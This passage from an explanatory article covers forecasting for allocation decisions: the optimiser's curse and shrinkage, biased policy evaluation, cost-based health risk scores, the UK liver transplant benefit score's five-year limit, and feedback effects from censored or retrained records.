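The ordinary two-step method also did fairly well, cutting costs by 16 percent. It forecast the mean by least squares, assumed normally distributed errors and calculated the quantile from that distribution. Its margin of error overlaps with that of the best method, so the test doesn't clearly show which is better. But when Ban and Rudin added more summary statistics of past demand as features, which helped the weighting method, the two-step method's cost rose to about eight times that of the day-of-the-week method, with a very wide margin of error.

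More features also require more data. In Ban and Rudin's guarantee for plain quantile regression, one part of the error grows with the number of features divided by the square root of the number of past cases, so keeping that part constant with twice as many features takes four times as many cases. Another part shrinks slowly as data is added when there are many features. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, halving it takes about 8 times as much data with two features and 128 times as much with ten. These are worst-case limits, and actual errors may be much smaller.

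### Forecasting the whole distribution

A quantile forecast works only if the programme knows which quantile it needs. In the two-clinic example, the right level is the 84th percentile with 250 boxes and the 34th with 180, so a forecaster trained for one budget would be wrong for the other. Cristian, Harsha and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient End-to-End Learning for Decision-Making* that when several products share a limited stock, no general formula gives the best decision. In that case, a forecaster trained separately from the optimiser has to supply a whole distribution.

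One way to forecast uncertain demand is to assume a family of distributions, such as the normal, and forecast the mean and variance. Another is to produce many possible outcomes, called *scenarios*, and let the optimiser find the allocation that performs best on average across them. *Decision-Aware Learning for Optimizing Health Supply Chains* (Chung, Rostami and colleagues, 2022) uses scenarios to allocate medicines in Sierra Leone. Its forecaster is a random forest, a collection of decision trees, and each tree's forecast serves as one scenario.

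Using more scenarios increases computing time, because the optimiser must handle all of them at once. *Contextual Decision Making* (Hong, Huang and Li, 2026) shows that the regret from using a limited number of scenarios, m, is at most proportional to 1/√m. Cutting this upper bound to a tenth therefore takes 100 times as many scenarios. Extra scenarios do not correct errors in the forecast distribution, which only more data or a better model can reduce.

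As an alternative to learning the whole distribution, Hong and colleagues consider estimating the expected cost of each decision directly, for example with the weighting scheme of Bertsimas and Kallus. This also needs a lot of data. They prove that, for a class of such methods that give every past case a weight of zero or more, worst-case regret can't shrink faster than n^(−4/(d+4)), where n is the number of past cases and d the number of features. Halving the regret then takes at least 4 times as much data with four features and 16 times as much with twelve.

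Learning the whole demand distribution can be easier than learning the expected cost directly. If demand changes gradually with the weather but costs jump when demand passes a threshold, the distribution may vary more smoothly than the expected cost, so a model can learn more from similar cases. A distribution forecast can also serve several teams that face the same demand but have different prices or budgets. After tests on stock ordering, product placement and fresh-food retail, Hong and colleagues conclude that neither approach is best everywhere.

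The data problem is worst when demands are linked across products, places and hours, because the forecaster must also learn how they vary together. Er and Liu's hospital test included a method that forecast average arrivals, drew 500 scenarios around them and optimised over those. This method cost much less than plugging in the mean, but with 20 weeks of data the single corrected forecast cost 31 percent less than the scenario method. The gap narrowed slowly as the data grew. The test also favoured the scenario method, because the simulated arrivals followed the same type of distribution as its scenarios.

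A forecast that fits well overall can still lead to a poor decision. *Decision-Weighted Flow Matching for Contextual Stochastic Optimization* (2026) points out that a model can match the true distribution closely as a whole and still be wrong in the regions that most affect the optimiser. If the target for a single product is the 75th percentile of demand, only errors in that percentile matter. Liu gives an example of three customer types whose demand distributions are quite different but share the same 70th percentile, 10 units. If that percentile is the target, the right order is 10 units for all three.

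## Why chosen options disappoint: the optimiser's curse

Besides an allocation, the optimiser produces a number: the total benefit the allocation would bring if the forecasts were true, v̂·w(v̂). A programme may quote this *promised total* in a grant application or use it to compare plans. In the four-person example, Forecast A's promised total was 20 + 16 = 36, and the programme delivered 18. Forecast B's was 9 + 7.1 = 16.1, and the programme delivered 16. The difference is the *disappointment*:

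disappointment = v̂·w(v̂) − v·w(v̂)

Regret instead compares the delivered total with the best possible total. Forecast A led to a disappointment of 18 and no regret, while Forecast B led to a regret of 2 and almost no disappointment.

Even when forecasts err upwards as often as downwards, the chosen options disappoint on average. A candidate can have a high forecast because it is good or because its forecast happened to be too high, and an optimiser that picks high forecasts picks both kinds. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its name.

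### How large the overestimate is

Suppose three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. That average is 0.56 with two options, 1.16 with five, 1.54 with ten and about 2 with thirty. The effect remains when a programme serves many people at once. If a thousand candidates would all benefit equally and the programme serves the 200 with the highest forecasts, those forecasts are on average 1.4 standard deviations too high.

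Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof for the choice of a single option, and it carries over to allocations. Write w for the best allocation under the truth and ŵ for the one the optimiser picks. The forecast total of ŵ is at least that of w, and its true total is at most that of w. Therefore

v̂·ŵ − v·ŵ ≥ v̂·w − v·w.

The right side is the forecast error for one fixed allocation, which averages zero when the forecasts are unbiased. The left side is the disappointment, so the average disappointment can't be negative. It is positive whenever noise sometimes makes another allocation's forecast higher than the best one's. The proof doesn't assume that the errors are normally distributed or independent.

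Equal true values are the worst case, because the estimates then differ only by noise. When the true values of the three options are evenly spaced, the disappointment shrinks as the gap between neighbours grows:

| Gap, in standard deviations of noise | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

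These figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) issued after a reader found an error in their simulation. The original paper reported a disappointment of only 0.22 at a gap of 1. Some disappointment remains even when the best option usually wins, because it tends to lose when its own estimate is low.

Shared errors also reduce the curse. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is one unit too high or one unit too low with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, and the chosen option's estimate is half a unit too high on average. If both estimates rest on the same assumption, such as the amount of oil in one field, they are too high or too low together, and the chosen option's average error is zero. For N equally good options, *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the size of the curse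 as √(V(1 − λ))·m_N, where V is the variance of the errors, λ can be read as the share of that variance common to all options, and m_N is the average maximum of N standard normal draws. With ten options and half the variance in common, the average overestimate falls from 1.54 to 1.09 standard deviations.

Researchers in other fields described the problem earlier. Harrison and March wrote about "postdecision surprises" in 1984, and Smith and Winkler took the term from them. In 1989 the investment researcher Richard Michaud argued that programs for building share portfolios in effect maximise estimation error, because they invest heavily in shares whose returns are overestimated and whose risks are underestimated.

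The optimiser's curse is closely related to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates a prize tends to win it. *Decision System Engineering* cites a review in which students bid for a jar worth $8.00 and the average winning bid was $10.01. Groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made money. If bidders also differ in bias, the winner tends to have both a more optimistic bias and a larger random error on the high side.

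### When only the promise is wrong

Andrew Gelman, in the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the curse inflates the estimate of value but does not make the decision bad. With equally noisy estimates and no other information, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet. A programme that has to fill its places anyway loses nothing by overestimating their total value.

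The inflated total can still lead a funder to a bad decision. Suppose one programme chose its plan from three options and another chose from ten. If all the plans are equally good and their forecasts equally noisy, the second programme's predicted value will be higher by 0.69 standard deviations of forecast error on average, only because it compared more options. The inflation also matters when the funder is deciding whether a programme is worth its cost, because that decision depends on the size of the benefit as well as the ranking.

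### Shrinkage

An estimate can be right on average in two senses. Repeated estimates of a clinic whose true benefit is 60 may average 60, or the true benefits of all clinics estimated at 60 may average 60. Noisy estimates can be right in the first sense but not the second, and the optimiser's curse comes from assuming that the first implies the second.

Suppose clinics' true benefits average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and estimates have noise with a standard deviation of 10. A clinic with an estimate of 70 might be a 60 with a lucky error or an 80 with an unlucky one, but there are many more 60s than 80s. *Shrinkage* corrects for this by pulling each estimate towards the prior average, m:

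shrunk estimate = α·v̂ᵢ + (1 − α)·m, where α = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true benefits and σ that of the noise. In the example, α = 100/(100 + 100) = 1/2, so an estimate of 70 becomes 60 and an estimate of 30 becomes 40. If the prior is right, clinics with an estimate of 70 have an average true benefit of 60. Optimising with the shrunk estimates therefore produces no disappointment on average, which is why Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking them.

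When every candidate has the same prior and the same noise, shrinkage multiplies each estimate by the same factor α and adds the same constant. This changes the predicted total but not the ranking, so the choice can change only if costs differ or places can be left empty. For example, if each clinic costs 65, an estimate of 70 justifies the spending, but a shrunk estimate of 60 does not.

Unequal noise can change the ranking itself. Take a second clinic with an estimate of 80 but noise of 20. Its α is 100/(100 + 400), or 0.2, so its shrunk estimate is 56, and it falls behind the clinic with an estimate of 70. (Candidates from groups with poorer records move towards the average in the same way, which a later section takes up.)

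The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated a charity evaluator ranking 30 projects by estimated lives saved per million dollars. The true effects had a standard deviation of 100 around zero. The estimation error had a standard deviation of 50 for half the projects and 200 for the other, "speculative" half. When the evaluator ranked projects by raw estimates, a speculative project came first 93 percent of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Taking the top project from the well-measured half saved nearly twice as many lives. With shrinkage, which multiplied the well-measured estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2, the evaluator picked a well-measured project 90 percent of the time and saved more lives than with any of the other strategies.

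This worked because the simulation supplied the correct prior and noise. In practice an evaluator sees only the estimates, whose spread mixes true differences with errors. If the variance of the noise is known, subtracting it from the variance of the estimates gives the true variance, so estimates with a variance of 200 and noise with a variance of 100 imply a true variance of 100. But titotal points out that reliable figures for the noise mostly exist where the evidence is already good. Treating shared errors as independent shrinks the estimates too much, and the correction also depends on how often extreme effects and extreme errors occur.

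GiveWell, a charity evaluator, makes no general correction for the curse, citing difficulties of this kind, and believes that its close scrutiny of each programme already reduces the problem. However, it multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming by 0.13 because that estimate rests largely on follow-ups to a single experiment. Adding a full correction would discount the estimate twice for the same luck. titotal is only partly persuaded, since equally scrutinised programmes can still have estimates that differ greatly in uncertainty.

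Shrinkage also corrects for only some kinds of selection. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) considers a company that tests many product changes and launches the successful ones. A Bayesian estimate for each launched change needs no further adjustment. If the company instead tests one change many times and keeps only the successful tests, the estimate needs adjusting, because the discarded tests were also evidence about that change.

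### Ranking by a pessimistic bound

*Robust optimisation* chooses the allocation whose worst case is best. The analyst first specifies a set of plausible true values, for example everything within h margins of error of the forecast. Ben-Haim shows that with a separate margin sᵢ for each candidate, the worst-case total of an allocation is

(v̂₁ − h·s₁)w₁ + … + (v̂ₙ − h·sₙ)wₙ.

The optimiser then runs as usual, but on v̂ᵢ − h·sᵢ instead of v̂ᵢ. If the margins are equal, every forecast drops by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. If they are unequal, the ranking can depend on h. For the clinics with estimates of 80 and 70 and margins of 20 and 10, the first ranks higher at h = 0.5, by 70 to 65, the two tie at h = 1, and the second ranks higher at h = 1.5, by 55 to 50.

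Robust optimisation needs no prior, but someone has to choose h, and that choice depends partly on how much the programme wants to avoid a bad result. The two methods also treat weak candidates differently. In the clinic example, shrinkage raises an estimate from 30 to 40, whereas a pessimistic bound lowers it.

The adjusted total is a cautious floor and will usually underestimate what the programme delivers. It can also fail as a floor if the analyst sets h for one option at a time. A bound 1.64 standard deviations below an unbiased, normally distributed estimate is below the true value 95 percent of the time. But if the programme picks the option with the highest estimate from ten equally good ones, that option's bound is above its true value 40 percent of the time. Keeping that risk to 5 percent requires a margin of about 2.57 standard deviations.

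Assuming that every chosen candidate turns out badly at once is also very cautious. An alternative uncertainty set limits the combined size of the errors, so they can't all be extreme together. If k people are served and their errors are independent with the same standard deviation σ, the deduction from the total falls from h·σ·k to h·σ·√k. For 25 people, the new deduction is a fifth as large.

*Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) sets the margin of error with conformal prediction, which measures how far a forecaster missed on past cases kept out of its training and makes the margin wide enough to cover most of those misses. The method works with any forecaster, as long as new cases resemble the past ones. Its usual guarantee is for a typical case, though, so it may not hold for the atypical cases an optimiser picks.

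The optimiser's curse also affects the stocking problems of the previous section. If a clinic chooses the order that would have cost least over the past year, that order's average cost last year is an overly optimistic estimate of its cost next year. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) estimates this optimism and adds it to the average. *Smoothed $f$-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) instead plans for the worst demand distribution close to the historical one, which limits the chance of underestimating the cost. Without such protection, that chance does not shrink to zero as the data grow, although the size of the error does.

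### Estimating the value of a policy from fresh data

The simplest way to correct the promised total is to choose options with one set of data and estimate their value with another. The errors that inflated the estimates for the chosen options in the first set don't recur in the second. This changes the reported total but not the ranking, and it requires enough data to split.

*Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (Gupta, Huang and Rusmevichientong, 2021) gives an example in which 14 projects are each worth +1 and 86 are each worth −1. Each project is measured three times, with a variance of 2 per measurement, and the optimiser funds every project whose average measurement is positive. The estimated total value of the funded projects averages 18.36, but their true total value averages 2.97.

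Cross-validation repeatedly holds out one measurement, chooses using the other two, and scores the choice on the one held out. It gives −1.86, which suggests funding nothing, since that would be worth 0. The figure is almost exactly right for a policy based on two measurements, but the programme has three.

Gupta and colleagues use all the data and correct the promised total directly. They estimate how fast it would rise if the measurements were slightly noisier, and calculate from that rate how much of the total is due to noise. This gives 2.95. The method assumes a linear objective, a known feasible set, and unbiased estimates with roughly normal errors. It becomes more accurate as the number of projects grows, even if the data on each stay scarce. An analyst can also use it to score many policies on the same data and choose between them, for instance to decide how strongly to shrink the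 estimates.

Shrinkage would change the choice here because the programme can leave places empty. If it knew that 14 percent of projects were worth +1, it should fund only projects with an average measurement above about 0.6. The expected delivered total would then rise from 2.97 to about 7.5.

### When the evaluating model is biased too

Gupta and colleagues assume unbiased estimates. Many programmes can't check whether theirs are unbiased, because they never see what would have happened under a different decision. Analysts therefore often fill in the missing outcomes with a fitted model and use them to estimate the value of a *policy*, a rule that assigns decisions to people. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found this method in 53 of the 55 relevant papers they identified in *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024.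 Of those 53, 35 used the same model to choose the policy and to evaluate it.

Training a second model on separate data doesn't solve the problem if both models have the same bias. In one of Bastani and colleagues' examples, the benefit of a treatment rises steadily with the dose, up to 10 at 99 percent of the maximum dose, and then falls to zero at the maximum. A straight line through the origin fits this well, with a typical error of about 0.6, but it puts the best dose at the maximum, where the forecast benefit is 9.95 and the true benefit is zero. Any other large sample would give the same line and so appear to confirm the result.

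Shrinkage itself can cause such a bias when applied to regression coefficients. Suppose nearly all past refugees went to city B, and their chance of work depended on their education but not on the city. The data can't show whether education matters everywhere or only in B. A common form of shrinkage, *ridge regression*, splits the effect evenly between these two explanations. The model then wrongly forecasts that refugees with little education would do better in city A. A second model trained on other refugees makes the same split, so if it is used to evaluate a policy of sending refugees with little education to A, the policy looks beneficial when it has no effect.

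Bastani and colleagues also built a simulation of refugee resettlement across 43 American locations in which no assignment could raise the expected employment rate. The usual model-based evaluation still reported gains of around 60 percent. Published studies that used the same evaluation on real refugee data had reported gains of 22 to 75 percent. The method can therefore report gains of that size when no real gain is possible, but the simulation can't show how much of the published gains is real.

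*Inverse probability weighting* does not use the model. It uses only the refugees whom the old system sent where the new policy would have sent them, and weights each one by the inverse of the chance of that placement. Someone who had a 1 in 20 chance of going to that city counts 20 times. The estimate is unbiased if the chances are known, none of them is zero, and the policy was chosen using other data. With 43 possible locations, few refugees match, so the estimate is very noisy. Adding a fitted model can reduce the noise. As long as the weighting corrects the model's errors, a poor model widens the margin of error but does not bias the estimate.

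Both kinds of evaluation change only the reported gain, not the assignment. After Bastani and colleagues privately shared their criticism, one of the refugee research teams established gains using estimates that do not rely on a model.

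## Forecasts that understate a group's need

Suppose need for a service follows the same normal distribution in two groups of 1,000 people, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A programme gives its 400 places to the people with the highest forecast need. If every forecast is exact, the cut-off is 58.4 and each group gets 200 places. If every forecast for the second group is 5 points too low, the cut-off drops to 56.2 because the programme still has 400 places to fill. The first group then gets 268 places and the second gets 132.

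The total need served falls by only 0.7 percent, from 25,599 to 25,430. The bias moves 68 places, all between people near the cut-off. The people who lose a place have an average need of 59.7, compared with 57.3 for those who gain one.

| Forecasts for the second group too low by | Places for the first group | Places for the second group | Fall in total need served |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
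| 2.5 | 235 | 165 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 268 | 132 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 326 | 74 | 2.3% |

Doubling the bias from 2.5 to 5 points roughly doubles the number of places that move, but it quadruples the loss in total need, because those who gain places and those who lose them also differ more in need. A small bias can therefore shift many places between groups while regret stays close to zero, so the forecaster would look nearly perfect in an evaluation that reports only regret. The bias also shifts a larger share of places when places are scarcer. With 40 places instead of 400 and a bias of 5 points, the first group gets 31 and the second gets 9.

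### Forecasting cost instead of illness

A forecaster learns to predict its *training target*, the quantity recorded in the past cases it learns from. If the target differs from what the programme cares about, the error in each forecast has two parts:

forecast − true need = (forecast − target) + (target − true need).

Ordinary accuracy tests measure only the first part. If the target is 5 points too low for one group, a model that forecasts the target perfectly produces the 268–132 split.

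The commercial risk scores used to choose patients for care-management programmes, which offer extra nursing time and appointments, can have a target of this kind. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used score at a large academic hospital. They had the score's inputs, its training target and the patients' later health records. Their sample covered 2013 to 2015 and consisted of insured patients, 6,079 who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

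The score was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the coming year, and it did so about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5 percent of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

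The difference arises because Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including poverty, which makes it harder to reach a doctor even with insurance, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' own biases. An accurate forecast of spending will therefore tend to rank a Black patient below an equally ill White patient. More data would not fix this, and it happened even though the algorithm did not use race.

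To estimate how many places the bias shifted, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A real forecast would probably not raise the share this far, because the simulation used illnesses recorded during the year the score was meant to forecast.

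The researchers ran a second test that was closer to what a developer could do. They trained three new models that differed only in their target, and compared the patients in the top 3 percent of each model's forecasts.

| Training target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
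| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target moved the shares of costs and conditions by less than 5 percentage points, but the Black share of patients nearly doubled.

Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. The share would have been 18.3 percent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 29.2 percent if it had enrolled the same number of patients based on forecast illness.

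Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new target that combined health and cost, with the same features and training process, cut that excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. The researchers and the manufacturer planned to keep working together on a version for general release.

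The corrected target may still understate need, because people who rarely see a doctor get fewer diagnoses. The Black patients in the sample were sicker than the White patients but made fewer outpatient visits, 4.3 a year compared with 4.9.

### Risk and benefit

Even a perfect forecast of illness is not a forecast of how much a patient would gain from help. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. That assumption replaces a difficult question about the programme's effect with an ordinary forecasting problem, but it can fail. Suppose a programme has two places for these four patients:

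| Patient | Chance of hospital admission without help | Chance with help | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| B | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| C | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| D | 10% | 6% | 4 points |

Ranking by risk gives the places to A and B and prevents 0.30 admissions on average. Ranking by benefit gives them to B and C and prevents 0.45. The two rankings agree whenever benefit rises with risk, for example if the programme cuts everyone's risk by a fifth. They differ here because patient A's illness is too advanced for the programme to help much. If most people in one group were like patient C, ranking by risk would deny places to that group even though every risk forecast was correct.

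Ranking by benefit also has a drawback, because it passes over patient A, who is the worst off. Even with better forecasts, someone would still have to decide whether the programme should help the people in the worst position or prevent as many admissions as it can.

Benefit is harder to forecast than risk because records never show what would happen to the same patient both with and without help. ARMMAN's model dealt with this by forecasting how each mother would listen with and without a call. Such estimates need data from a randomised trial, or at least from similar people who did and didn't get help. Without such data, choosing a better target can still bring the forecast closer to benefit. For example, avoidable cost is closer than total cost to what a care-management programme can change, because these programmes mostly work by preventing the crises that put people in hospital.

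### A liver score with a five-year limit

The United Kingdom allocates many donated livers by forecast benefit. Until 2018, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients according to need (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*). In March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ donation, replaced this with a national scheme. The scheme was meant to increase the years of life gained from each liver and reduce deaths on the waiting list, according to the agency's page on the *National Liver Offering Scheme*.

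When a liver becomes available, an algorithm calculates a *Transplant Benefit Score* for each compatible patient and ranks the patients from highest to lowest. NHS Blood and Transplant defines the score as the patient's estimated five-year survival with that liver minus their estimated five-year survival on the waiting list. If T₁ is how many years the patient would live with the transplant and T₀ how many without it, then

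score = E[min(T₁, 5)] − E[min(T₀, 5)].

Suppose a young patient would live 4 years without a transplant and 40 with one, and an older patient would live 1 year without and 12 with. The young patient would gain 36 years and the older patient 11. But if the algorithm ignores everything after year five, it calculates a gain of 5 − 4 = 1 year for the young patient and 5 − 1 = 4 years for the older patient.

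In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues attribute younger patients' low scores to the algorithm's five-year limit on predicted survival. Younger patients are more likely than older ones to survive five years without a transplant, and about as likely to survive five years with one, so they appear to benefit less. The designers chose five years because data for longer periods were not readily available. A patient group warned in 2015, before the scheme began, that the limit would understate the benefit for younger patients.

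The limit also made the score close to a ranking by risk. About 85 percent of recipients survive for five years, so the first term of the formula is around 4.5 years for most groups of patients, and the score depends mainly on how soon a patient would die without a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues call this ironic because supporters of the new scheme had presented its forecast of survival after transplant as the main reason to adopt it.

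*Patients with cancer.* The algorithm forecast longer survival on the waiting list for a patient with liver cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without it, which lowered the cancer patient's score. For most of the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely got a liver through the score. The designers had fitted separate models for patients with and without cancer, using different sources of data. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in those data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. The fault showed up only when someone ran the same patient through both models.

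NHS Blood and Transplant re-estimated the models in October 2022 and removed the effect of inpatient status from the non-cancer models in May 2023, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. Attia, Rowe, Harrison and colleagues (2023) reported the cancer anomaly in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* and called for more transparency. Two years later, patient groups were still asking whether the 2022 change had worked as intended.

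*Younger patients.* The dispute over age became public in November 2023, when the *Financial Times* quoted Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, as saying that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score over three years, and that another 285 in that age group had received them by other routes. These figures show that younger patients can get a transplant through the score, but not how many would have received one if the score had included the years after the fifth.

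In April 2025, seven patient organisations responded jointly to an official review of the scheme. Their response, in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), quotes a 2024 modelling study. The study found that the forecast benefit was higher for older patients, even some not ill enough to qualify for the waiting list, than for many younger patients with very severe disease. The organisations asked for more weight on years of life beyond the fifth and for outside experts to check the calculation.

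They also asked the review to take quality of life into account, which the score leaves out. Some liver diseases ruin patients' quality of life long before they become life-threatening. One transplant recipient quoted in the response had itching so severe that sleep was almost impossible, and waited two years for a liver. Such patients can be listed outside the score, and the scheme directs about one liver in ten to them at random.

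The scheme's overall results don't reveal much about how it treats young patients, because it could save more lives in total and still pass over young patients who would gain decades. In the years before it began, 10 to 11 percent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 percent, according to the ninety-month review, and survival in the first year after a transplant has not changed detectably. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme saves more lives than the old one, as follow-up studies found, but suspect that part of the gain came from offering livers nationally.

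Near the end of 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* announced that the review committee had finished and that its recommendations would begin to be implemented. Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the 2023 paper on the cancer anomaly, is one of the two people leading that work. The allocation policy in force from October 2025, *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation*, listed only two changes from the previous version, and neither concerned the score.

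Narayanan and colleagues consider three ways to reduce the age bias. The first is to collect longer follow-up data, which would correct the target. The second is to keep the forecasts but constrain the optimiser so that the ages of recipients match what society considers fair. The third is to drop age as a feature, but they don't favour this because removing a sensitive feature usually does little for fairness and can make matters worse.

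A constraint can work well when the bias is the same for everyone in a group. In the example with two groups of 1,000, reserving 200 places for each group and ranking people within it would give the right allocation, because lowering every forecast in a group by 5 doesn't change the order inside it. But choosing those numbers requires already knowing that the two groups have equal need.

### Records shaped by past allocations

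The records a forecaster learns from often depend on what the programme did before. A clinic can't hand out medicine it doesn't have, so what it records is

consumption = the smaller of demand and stock.

Suppose two clinics each need 100 boxes a month. One has been receiving 120 and the other 60, so their records show consumption of 100 and 60. A model trained on these records forecasts the same amounts for next month, and if 160 boxes are available, the optimiser sends 100 to the first clinic and 60 to the second. Next month's records then match both forecasts. Sending 80 boxes to each clinic would supply the same total number of patients, so regret measured on that total is zero, but patients at the second clinic bear the whole shortage.

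When demand varies from month to month, forecasts based on past consumption can drift downwards. Suppose a clinic's demand averages 100 boxes a month with a standard deviation of 20, unused boxes expire, and each year the agency sets the monthly delivery equal to the previous year's average consumption. With deliveries of 100, the clinic runs out in half of all months and consumption averages 92. Deliveries of 92 lead to average consumption of 87, and deliveries of 87 lead to average consumption of 84. Unmet demand has then doubled from 8 boxes a month to 16, yet the forecasts appear too high because recorded consumption keeps falling below them.

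Statisticians call such records *censored*. The simplest correction divides the amount given out by the share of days the clinic had stock. If it gave out 60 boxes in the first 18 days of a 30-day month and then ran out, demand for the month was probably about 100. A fuller correction fits a probability distribution for demand, treating a month with boxes left over as an exact observation and a month that ended in a stock-out only as evidence that demand was at least as large as the stock. If a clinic runs out every month, the estimate depends heavily on the distribution the analyst assumes. Both corrections also miss patients who have stopped coming because they expect the shelves to be empty. An agency can measure their demand by sending extra stock to a few randomly chosen clinics and waiting to see how much consumption rises.

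Retraining after a successful programme causes a similar problem. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a risk score that correctly links a drug to emergency admissions. Doctors see the score and take patients off the drug, so fewer of them are admitted. An analyst who then fits a new score to the patients' original prescriptions and later admissions will underestimate the drug's danger.

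When places are limited, this bias can make a programme switch back and forth between two groups. Suppose a town and a village each have 100 patients, and without help 40 in the town and 30 in the village would need hospital admission. The programme halves this risk but has room for only one group. Each year it helps the group with the higher forecast, then retrains its forecasting model on that year's admissions.

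| Round | Forecast for the town | Forecast for the village | Group helped | Admissions from the town | Admissions from the village | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 | Town | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | Village | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| 3 | 40 | 15 | Town | 20 | 30 | 50 |

In round 2 the town loses its places because the programme worked there in round 1, and five more people go to hospital. The town gets help only in every other round, although it needs help more in every round.

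Liley and colleagues work out when a risk score settles under repeated retraining. Suppose a patient's risk without help is 60 percent, and the response to a score lowers the risk by half of the score. The first score is 60, so the risk falls to 30, which becomes the retrained score. The lower score leads to a weaker response, so the next scores are 45, 37.5 and so on, approaching 40. If the response instead lowers the risk by the whole score, the scores keep alternating between 60 and 0. In general, the scores settle if the response to a small change in the score is weak enough, and otherwise can swing between two values indefinitely.

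Neither outcome is satisfactory. A score that has settled at 40 correctly forecasts the risk for a patient who gets the usual response to that score, but it is 20 points below the patient's risk without help. Liley and colleagues also show that a more accurate modelling method can appear to perform worse than the one it replaces, because it is scored on outcomes that earlier interventions have changed, so an organisation might reject a better model.

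Records can understate need even when a programme has helped no one, because the people at highest risk are the first to disappear from them. Suppose 100 tenants each have a 50 percent chance of eviction every year and another 100 have a 10 percent chance. After two years, about 25 of the first group and 81 of the second are left. Their average risk is 19 percent, down from 30 percent among the original 200, although no individual's risk has changed. Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe (2025) prove in *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* that a programme which waits for more data can end up ranking people less well, even though its forecast for each person improves. The high-risk people who were easiest to identify have gone, and those who remain are harder to tell apart. The effect is stronger when risks vary more.

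Liley and colleagues discuss three remedies for the retraining problem. An analyst can model the effect of the intervention explicitly, but this requires recording each patient's condition more than once between the score and the outcome. Pooling data from earlier years also helps, though it can be hard to tell whether an old model has become inaccurate because the world has changed or because the programme has worked. The organisation can also specify exactly what it will do at each score, so that the next analyst can account for it. In medicine, this may make the procedure subject to medical device rules.

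The most direct remedy is a *hold-out set*, a random sample of people for whom nobody calculates a score, so that the score can't affect their care. Their outcomes show what the risk would be without the programme, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If the town held out 10 of its 100 patients, the estimate of their 40 percent risk would typically be off by about 15 points, too much to tell the town's risk from the village's. In a town with 10,000 patients, holding out 400 would reduce the typical error to about 2.4 points, but it would also lead to roughly 80 hospital admissions a year that the programme would have prevented.

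## Forecasts that are less precise for one group

Noise can move places between groups even when the forecasts for both are right on average. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have the same normal distribution of need, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The forecasts have a noise standard deviation of 0.5 for one group and 1 for the other, perhaps because the second group has shorter records. If a programme gives its 200 places to the people with the highest forecasts, the group with noisier forecasts gets 126 places (12.6 percent of its members) and the other group gets 74 (7.4 percent).

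Noise increases the variance of the forecasts, to 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 in the first group and 1 + 1 = 2 in the second, so their standard deviations are 1.12 and 1.41. The noisier group therefore has more very high and very low forecasts, but only the high ones matter when places are scarce.

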